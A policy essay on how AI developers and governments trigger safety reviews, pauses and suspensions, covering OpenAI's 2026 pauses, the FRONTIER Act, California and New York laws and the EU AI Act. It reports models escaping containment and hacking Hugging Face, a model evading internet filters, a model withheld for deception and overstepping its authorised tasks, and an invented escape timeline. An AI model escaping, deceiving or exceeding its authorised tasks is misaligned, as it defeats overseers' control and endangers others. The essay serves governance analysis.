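An early approval rule at OpenAI failed because Microsoft, the company's main investor, ignored it. In 2022 the two companies had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine with GPT-4 in India before the board approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, but days later confirmed that small trials had used an early version of the model and that the board had reviewed them only afterwards.

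The safety board's approval was compulsory, but the board relied on the companies to submit their plans. OpenAI's own directors were also badly informed. One learned of the trial from an employee, according to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

In 2024 OpenAI ran the tests it had promised, but rushed them. The Washington Post reported in July that the company's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Some employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

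OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months. Both accounts can be true, because red teamers look for all kinds of bad behaviour in successive versions of a model, whereas the rushed tests measured whether the model had reached a threshold in OpenAI's framework. The framework required OpenAI to run those tests but set no minimum time for them, so the company could comply and still make the tests only as thorough as the launch date allowed.

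The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI staff and outside groups were getting days to test new models, when they had once had months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is a reasonable answer for standard tests that a computer can repeat, but it is less convincing for abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which people tend to find by working with a model for a long time.

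Google had a similar problem with a duty to publish. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, but did not publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Outside experts complained that the card contained little about safety. Google explained the delay by calling the first release "experimental". The promise covered public releases, so whether Google had broken it depended on whether an experimental version that anyone could use counted as a public release. Sixty British parliamentarians thought it did, and in August 2025 they accused the company of breaking its commitments.

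None of these episodes is known to have caused serious harm, and the accounts of rushed testing come mostly from current or former staff whom the newspapers did not name. But in each case, as a launch approached, a review or report was skipped or was shorter or later than people had expected. Only the review in India was skipped, and no rule clearly prohibited the shorter or later reviews and reports.

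### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer and autumn of 2026 points the other way. In July, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, recounts, several of its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped or delayed work several times:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Why |
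|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release | The incident and the Astra tests |
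| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Reported on 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests fell short of its standards |

The framework required some of this. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown that followed as required by the framework.

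That is nearly right, but OpenAI had promised safeguards during development for a model that "reaches" the Critical threshold, and it had not yet found that Astra did. It treated its uncertainty as enough to trigger the safeguards. This cautious reading mattered because OpenAI needed more than three weeks to settle the question. Under the narrower reading, the company could have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker security.

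Other steps went beyond the framework. The two-week pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release, not just Astra, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it wanted time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It conceded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

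OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also looks discretionary. The 2025 framework tied its compulsory safeguards to biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. It had no threshold at which a tendency to deceive would, by itself, bar a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

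OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the first Astra model had crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after the first warning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the most capable it had ever broadly deployed. The release was consistent with the framework, because the framework allowed Critical models to be released with safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient, and OpenAI had strengthened its protections since the warning.

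### Who made the decisions

In its posts about the August pauses, OpenAI uses "we" throughout and does not name a board or committee as the decision-maker or mention the Safety Advisory Group. Management explained the decisions publicly. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman explained the August pause on X by recalling that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, gave the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

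On the public evidence, OpenAI's management made each decision to pause. The Safety and Security Committee may have pressed for the pauses in private, and its power to halt a release may have given more influence to employees who wanted a pause, but there is no public sign that it ordered one. The pauses show that executives can choose caution, but they are little guide to what the committee would do if executives wanted to go ahead with a release and it disagreed.

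The circumstances also made caution easier. The Hugging Face incident was public and embarrassing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. Fortune (2026) observed in September, after Anthropic had paused some training too, that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Nothing comparable had happened before the launch of GPT-4o, when a delay would have set OpenAI back and brought it little credit. A company that stops itself to protect its reputation may well act differently when only its own staff know of the danger.

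OpenAI slowed down in 2026 even though its closest rival, Anthropic, had announced no plan to do so. In August Anthropic was saying that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. OpenAI's decision is evidence that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes use its discretion to stop. OpenAI has since said that its pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It now wants developers to agree on thresholds at which all of them must show that their safeguards work before continuing. It would have less reason to ask for a common rule if it were confident that every developer would keep pausing voluntarily.

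OpenAI's preparedness team supplies the evidence for such decisions, but whether the team still exists is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI denies this. The dispute matters because a duty triggered by a Critical finding depends on people with the time and standing to make that finding.

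### The reviews OpenAI now requires

OpenAI has turned some of these choices into rules. The first, which it described in August, covers alerts. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

Under this rule, the work should stop unless somebody is convinced that the model is safe, whereas most clauses in developers' frameworks take effect only once somebody is convinced that a model is dangerous. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent of the amount used to run the monitored models, and the words "expected to" leave the teams some discretion.

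People and equipment can still fail under such a rule. In September an internal research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, and the emergency stop did not work properly, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September while training was still paused, argued that developers "should be required" to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI called that an aspiration.

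OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* went further on 18 November, introducing safety cases and requiring a review both before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff and before it moves from there to the public. The first review closes a gap in the old arrangements, which concentrated on public release even though the July and September incidents both happened inside the company. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

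The automatic stop is the most strictly mandatory trigger in any of these arrangements. Reaching the internet is a fairly definite event that a machine can detect, so no one has to decide whether it is serious enough to require a stop. In the reviews between stages, people must still judge whether a safety case is good enough, and they will often have to do so with a release date approaching.

OpenAI has begun to let outsiders watch some of this work. Two days before it announced the compulsory reviews, it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, about a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, at OpenAI's invitation. The plan includes rules on conflicts of interest and procedures for settling disputes and publishing results.

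## The FRONTIER Act and American state laws

Anthropic and OpenAI can revise any promise in their own frameworks, but they could not revise a statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a detailed proposal for one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they had released seven weeks earlier. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) responded with a statement titled *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

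### Who must act and who may

The July bill sorts developers by size. A frontier developer, one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. A large developer is a frontier developer that also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it did. Very large developers, a tier that starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also hire a verifier.

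A verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, is a private body licensed by the government. An auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the precautions are good enough. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the scheme, but only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model.

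| Clause | Who acts | Verb | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(h) | Developer | shall | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
| 4(g)(4) | Under Secretary | shall | Review incident reports from developers |
| 4(g)(4) | Under Secretary | may | Review incident reports from the public |
| 5(f) | Verifier | shall | Submit an assessment at least every six months |
| 5(h) | Under Secretary | may | Order an extra assessment |
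| 5(i) | Verifier | shall | File a supplemental report within seven days of certain findings |
| 5(p) | Verifier | shall | Refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours |
| 8(a) | Secretary | may | Suspend or restrict the model |
| 8(g) | Secretary | shall | Lift the order once the risk has passed |

The bill requires information to be passed upward but leaves acting on it optional. Officials do have to review developers' incident reports, but the bill doesn't define the review or set a deadline for it.

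The Act also puts more pressure on the Secretary to lift an order than to issue one. The Secretary must answer a developer's request to end a suspension within 14 days, but has no deadline for responding when a verifier refers a dangerous model. The drafters had good reason to protect companies, since a suspension could do a business great harm and an official might be slow to admit a mistake. But they gave the public no matching protection against an official who never acts on a referral.

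The public would find it hard to see when the Secretary had not used the power to issue orders. Twice a year the Secretary must tell Congress about every order issued, renewed or lifted, but not about referrals that led to no order. Developers must publish redacted copies of the regular assessments, but not of the supplemental reports that verifiers file when something has changed for the worse. State attorneys general who opt in would receive those reports and the referrals, so a few people outside the department would know when the power had not been used. A clause requiring the Secretary to answer every referral in writing by a fixed deadline would reveal this without forcing anyone to suspend a model.

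### Licences and thresholds

The Under Secretary must write rules under which certain findings require a verifier to lose its licence. The bill prescribes six of them:

- The verifier's plan for its work is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- It has lost its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified turn out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe.
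- Technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other obligations under the bill.

A verifier can avoid the fourth finding by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to carry it out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. They need that incentive because the developer hires them and injured people could sue them only for wilful misconduct.

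The duty to revoke a verifier's license still depends on a finding, and nobody is required to look for grounds to make one. An Under Secretary who had licensed only two or three verifiers might also hesitate to revoke a license, since the largest developers need a verifier to meet their own obligations.

Licensing also determines when the scheme begins. Very large developers must hire a verifier within a year of the day the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity for the work. The bill sets no date for that first licence, so the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary never granted one.

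The Under Secretary may raise the bill's coverage thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and must consider every two years whether to do so, but cannot lower them. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to take account of more efficient algorithms. Such algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power, which would call for a lower threshold, but only Congress could set one.

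### A model escapes, day by day

Suppose the bill is fully in force and a very large developer is testing a research model. The events in this table are invented, though the first resembles OpenAI's July 2026 accident.

| Day | What happens | How the chain can lawfully stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model breaks out of its test environment and enters another company's servers. Staff shut it down within an hour. | The developer reasonably concludes that this was not "loss of control", a term the bill does not define, and files no report. |
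| 3 | The developer's report reaches the Under Secretary, who must review it. | The review has no deadline, so the report waits. |
| 5 | The Under Secretary has read the report and considers ordering an extra assessment. | The Under Secretary decides against it and need not explain why. |
| 10 | The verifier learns of the escape and starts to examine it. | The verifier never asks about incidents, and the developer does not volunteer the news. |
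| 20 | The verifier determines that its last favourable finding no longer holds and that catastrophe is an imminent risk. | The verifier thinks the risk serious but not imminent, so it has no duty to refer the matter. |
| 23 | The referral reaches the Secretary. | The Secretary does nothing. |
| 27 | The supplemental report reaches the Under Secretary and the developer. | The developer describes what it intends to do, and its plan falls short of the verifier's advice. |
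| 30 | The Secretary suspends the model with a provisional order. | The risk passes, and the Secretary must lift the order. |
| 70 | The Secretary rejects the developer's challenge and issues a final order. | The Secretary issues no final order, and the provisional one lapses on day 75. |
| 160 | The final order reaches its 90-day limit. | The Secretary makes no new finding, and the order lapses. |

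Some of these outcomes would be reasonable, since an escape that staff contain within an hour may need no more than a careful report. The Secretary could also act much faster by issuing a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and no referral. In an emergency, the Secretary could issue one on the first day without notice. Violating an order would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million per day and, if the violation is wilful, up to ten years in prison.

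If everyone waits, however, the developer can keep using the model, because nothing in the bill's text requires it to stop before day 30. The developer must respond to the verifier's recommendations, but only later regulations from the Under Secretary could require it to carry them out.

The timetable for a final order is tight. The developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, five days remain before the provisional order lapses. The Secretary cannot issue a final order before deciding the challenge, or a second provisional order on the same facts. If the decision came a week late, the provisional order would already have lapsed, and no order would restrict the model.

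A smaller frontier developer would have no verifier, so the steps from day 10 to day 27 would not apply. The Under Secretary would have to review the developer's report but would have no duty to tell the Secretary about it.

### Deadlines without a budget

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary from Rep. Trahan's office, lists three sets of rules that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days of enactment. The rules cover safety frameworks, verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The Under Secretary must also set up two confidential reporting systems in the same period.

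A single sentence in the bill's list of definitions creates the post and lets the Secretary choose who fills it. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire technical staff. The fees it allows may cover only the cost of registering large developers. A court could enforce the 180-day deadlines, since each applies to a definite act, but it could not supply the experts needed to write good rules. An office without staff might meet the deadlines with thin regulations that leave the difficult judgments to verifiers.

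The Department of Commerce already has a body that tests models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under new agreements. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers this too little to assess models systematically. Sexton recommends at least $100 million a year, the figure in the Great American AI Act draft.

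CAISI's independence is also in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be exposed to similar pressure, because the Secretary would appoint them without a fixed term.

### What California and New York require

The FRONTIER Act's "shall review" and "may review" wording appears to come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 uses nearly the same words to require the state's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers and to allow it to review reports from the public. The federal drafters also seem to have borrowed SB 53's quarterly summaries of the risk from models that a company uses internally.

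The distinction makes sense as a way to limit officials' workload, since members of the public could send in thousands of mistaken reports. But an employee who reveals an incident that the company concealed also counts as a member of the public, so officials are allowed to ignore the report most likely to expose a broken duty. SB 53 protects employees who raise such concerns from retaliation, but the July federal bill does not.

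California's SB 53 counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and it normally gives developers 15 days to report. The federal bill drops the injury condition and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, so that escape probably didn't meet California's definition of a loss-of-control incident, though it probably would have met the federal one.

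SB 53 relies on publicity and fines. Developers must publish and follow safety frameworks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but no official can suspend a model. The law's duties took effect in January 2026. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed.

New York's legislature originally went further, passing a Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended version requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers' duties start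 on 1 January 2027, so the office has no compulsory reports to examine yet.

The July bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the earlier draft limited its override of state law to three years. The July bill's override covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would take effect at once, while the new federal reporting system could take 180 days to open, or longer if the office were late. A court might spare existing state laws because the bill bars only "new" obligations. If those laws were overridden, developers could spend months with no duty to report incidents to anyone except law enforcement.

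### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The July bill never reached a vote of the full House. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, to add rules on containing models. In September, the legislative tracker LegiScan listed the bill as pending before the committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September.

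Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the new version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally attached to it, though he and Trahan are still talking. It competes with two proposals that rely less on discretion. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with support from both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally.

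Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three, partly because it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not apply for 18 months. All three proposals would have to start over in the next Congress if they do not pass before this one ends on 3 January 2027.

### Voluntary review and its limits

The Trump administration chose a voluntary system in an executive order of 2 June 2026. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) explains that the order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a framework under which developers could give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release. The agencies therefore had to offer the review, but companies could decline it. The order gave CAISI no role. The Decoder's *Trump's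 new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that it also ruled out any mandatory approval process.

By early August, officials had reportedly completed an outline and invited the leading companies to discuss it (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). Outsiders could not read the outline, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objected that only the participating companies would know the details. Without those details, no one else can tell whether officials skipped a step.

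The White House added a second order and an accord with developers in September. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. The accord had no dates until December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed on a target of 31 January 2027 for an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could keep its promise to hire auditors by signing a contract.

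Yet on 12 June, ten days after the order, the same administration used a discretionary power to issue an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton writes that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the model's safety evaluation. The government took no such action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining what had changed.

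This episode complicates the worry that overseers will leave their powers unused. The officials acted within days, but without a published test, and companies could not predict who would be next. The July bill tried to prevent a repeat by making its emergency orders the only way the executive branch could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still get around that limit by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export policy.

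### What the companies and Third Way propose

Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed federal laws that would bind them, so both have a stake in the details. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if their developers also had large AI revenues or research budgets. Developers would have to publish risk reports and regularly engage an independent evaluator, who could publish criticism.

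Anthropic lists several options for enforcement against dangerous models. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, chose an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or evaluator assessed the risk of catastrophe as significant. Under an option called "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. Under another, it would have to sue for a remedy, perhaps with temporary restrictions in an emergency.

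These limits would make a repeat of the Fable 5 directive less likely, but they would also leave the agency unable to act if it saw a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed. A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, took the narrower approach. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would need no licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although in June Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed any override without a federal law at least as strong as its framework. Anthropic called the leaked wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

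According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), OpenAI wants mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, but does not want regulators to decide whether developers may deploy them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can match. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds two weaknesses in a plan of this kind: CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the rule would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity.

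Sexton argues for a review that can stop a release. Sexton's memo compares frontier models to cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the United States already checks before they reach the public. Under this proposal, either CAISI or licensed verifiers could do the review, but someone would have to decide whether each model was safe to release, a decision the FRONTIER Act does not require.

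| Design | Is a review compulsory before release? | What happens if the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | No | The developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No, but the largest developers face continuing assessment | The developer may release |
| Anthropic's framework | No, but developers must engage evaluators regularly | The developer may release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes | The developer may release after a deadline |
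| Third Way's memo | Yes | The model waits |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, with approval | The model waits |

### Objections to compulsory vetting

Sexton concedes that government agencies can take years to make decisions, while developers release new models every few months. Delay does harm when a model would help researchers or let defenders find security flaws before attackers do. Sexton proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, which would reduce the harm, but everyone else would still have to wait. Mandatory pre-release review on CAISI's present budget would probably either delay harmless models or approve models after a superficial check.

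If a model must wait for approval, an administration could also punish a company it disliked by leaving its application unanswered. The company would find that harder to challenge than a written ban, because courts are slow to intervene when an agency delays. Supporters of vetting cite the Fable 5 affair as proof that the country needs a statute. Opponents can fairly reply that a statute would give the same officials permanent power to hold up models. Licensed verifiers would give the White House less direct control over the decision, but developers would pay them, and Sexton acknowledges that they could end up approving models without real scrutiny.

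A deadline would limit this abuse only if the model could be released when the deadline passed, but then an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through. So a legislature has to choose which mistake it would rather risk. I expect release by default would be tolerable for most products, but the argument for waiting gets stronger as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse.

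Vetting also depends on evaluators knowing what to test. Anthropic calls the field young and says a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Government approval might reassure customers more than the evidence justifies, and a developer might train its models to pass the official tests. Uncertainty about what to test weakens voluntary evaluations just as much, but a voluntary evaluator can change its methods without new regulations.

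Administration officials also worry about competition with China. Rules that bind only American companies could slow them while foreign rivals carry on, and heavy compliance costs could protect the largest developers from smaller competitors. Size thresholds could ease the burden on smaller developers by exempting them, but they do less about foreign competition. A law could require foreign developers to pass the same review before selling in the United States, but it could not stop them from building dangerous models or releasing them elsewhere.

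A check before public release can also come too late. OpenAI's incidents of July and September both began inside the company, so no rule about public release would have prevented them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power and the SAFE draft's evaluations both cover models that developers use internally, but an evaluation before internal use would still not prevent a model from escaping during training or the evaluation itself.

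## The European Union's AI Act

While Congress debated its bills, the European Union (EU) already had a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act uses both kinds of trigger. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, almost every power to intervene is optional. For other AI systems, such as software that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to treat first, a national authority must investigate once it has "sufficient reason" to think the system presents a risk.

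The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, enforce most of the other rules. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives the amended text.

### What the Commission may do about a model

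| Article | Who acts | Verb | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90(1) | Scientific panel | may | Alert the AI Office to a suspected risk |
| 90(2) | Commission | may | Use its powers to assess the matter |
| 91(1) | Commission | may | Request documents and information |
| 91(5) | Developer | shall | Supply the information |
| 92(1) | AI Office | may | Evaluate the model |
| 92(5) | Developer | shall | Give access for the evaluation |
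| 93(1) | Commission | may | Request fixes, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| 101(1) | Commission | may | Fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The developer must supply information and access only when the Commission asks for them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar power, since the company must hold a review if the Trust requests one.

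The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. It may send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". An alert needs the votes of a majority of the members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 must agree. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. It must tell the member states' representatives about any measure it takes, but it does not have to explain a decision to take none. An alert would still put the experts' reasons in writing, which would make inaction harder to defend if something went wrong.

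The later powers have their own conditions. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the developer's information was not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission may request measures against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the clause on withdrawing a model from the market does not mention an evaluation and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

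The European Commission's procedural regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), followed on 20 July. It lets officials demand as much access as a developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In an urgent case, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. If it opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it "shall close the proceedings by a decision". It has no duty to open a case, and no deadline for finishing one except a time limit on fines, which is five years from the conduct. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a maximum of ten years.

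This much discretion is sensible because it spares officials unnecessary work. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers as an escalating sequence that starts with requests for documents and ends with restrictions on the model. If officials had to go through the whole sequence for every suspicion, they would spend much of their time on harmless models. Developers may also fix a problem as soon as officials ask about it. The AI Office spent much of its first year on what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

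Officials get more from such talks when they can compel an answer. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to share its Mythos model with the EU, but only after months of requests. The Commission could not yet demand access.

### What developers must do

Developers have several duties that do not depend on a request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations may pose systemic risks. Under Article 55, its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These duties took effect in August 2025, although developers of models already on sale by then generally have until August 2027 to comply.

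A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the duties into more precise commitments. Companies may sign it to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has not.

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. A signatory must normally send its first report within two days of learning that its model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The separate deadline for cybersecurity matters because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention hacking. A company whose model broke into someone else's servers without causing clear damage could argue that it had nothing to report under the Act, but that argument would be harder to make under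 the Code.

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, except in two cases. A signatory can skip this testing if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

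A developer that uses either exception must justify doing so in its report to the AI Office. This resembles a reasoned waiver, except that the developer grants it to itself. A strict standard for who counts as a qualified evaluator would make a failed search more likely, while a loose one would let in weak evaluators. The AI Office held a workshop on this question and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

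The Code requires a signatory to reassess its safety framework within 12 months of putting the model on the market, and sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses that suggest the risks are no longer acceptable. The company decides whether it has such grounds, but it must do the yearly reassessment even if it finds none.

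### When a national authority must act

Article 79 is the Act's main mandatory trigger for AI systems other than general-purpose models. If a national authority has "sufficient reason to consider an AI system to present a risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights, it "shall carry out an evaluation". If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and give it no more than 15 working days to do so. If the company doesn't comply, the authority must restrict the system. Article 80 imposes a similar duty when an authority has sufficient reason to think that a company has wrongly classified its system as low-risk.

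The steps after the first are fairly strict, so authorities have discretion mainly in deciding what counts as "sufficient reason". Suppose a nurse reports that a hospital's triage software ranked three seriously ill patients too low. One authority might open an evaluation the same day. Another might first want to know how many patients the software ranked correctly, or whether nurses without it make the same mistake as often. The second authority could wait months for those figures without breaking the law, because the Act does not specify how much evidence is enough or how soon the authority must decide.

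An authority must also judge whether there is a "risk". The Act takes the term's meaning from the EU's general law on product checks, under which a product presents a risk if the possible harm exceeds what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended use. An authority can therefore accept that the software harms some patients and still conclude that the duty has not begun.

Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act. Under Article 85, the authority must take complaints "into account" in its work, but a complaint alone is not sufficient reason. An authority that had received many consistent complaints would find it harder to claim that it lacked sufficient reason.

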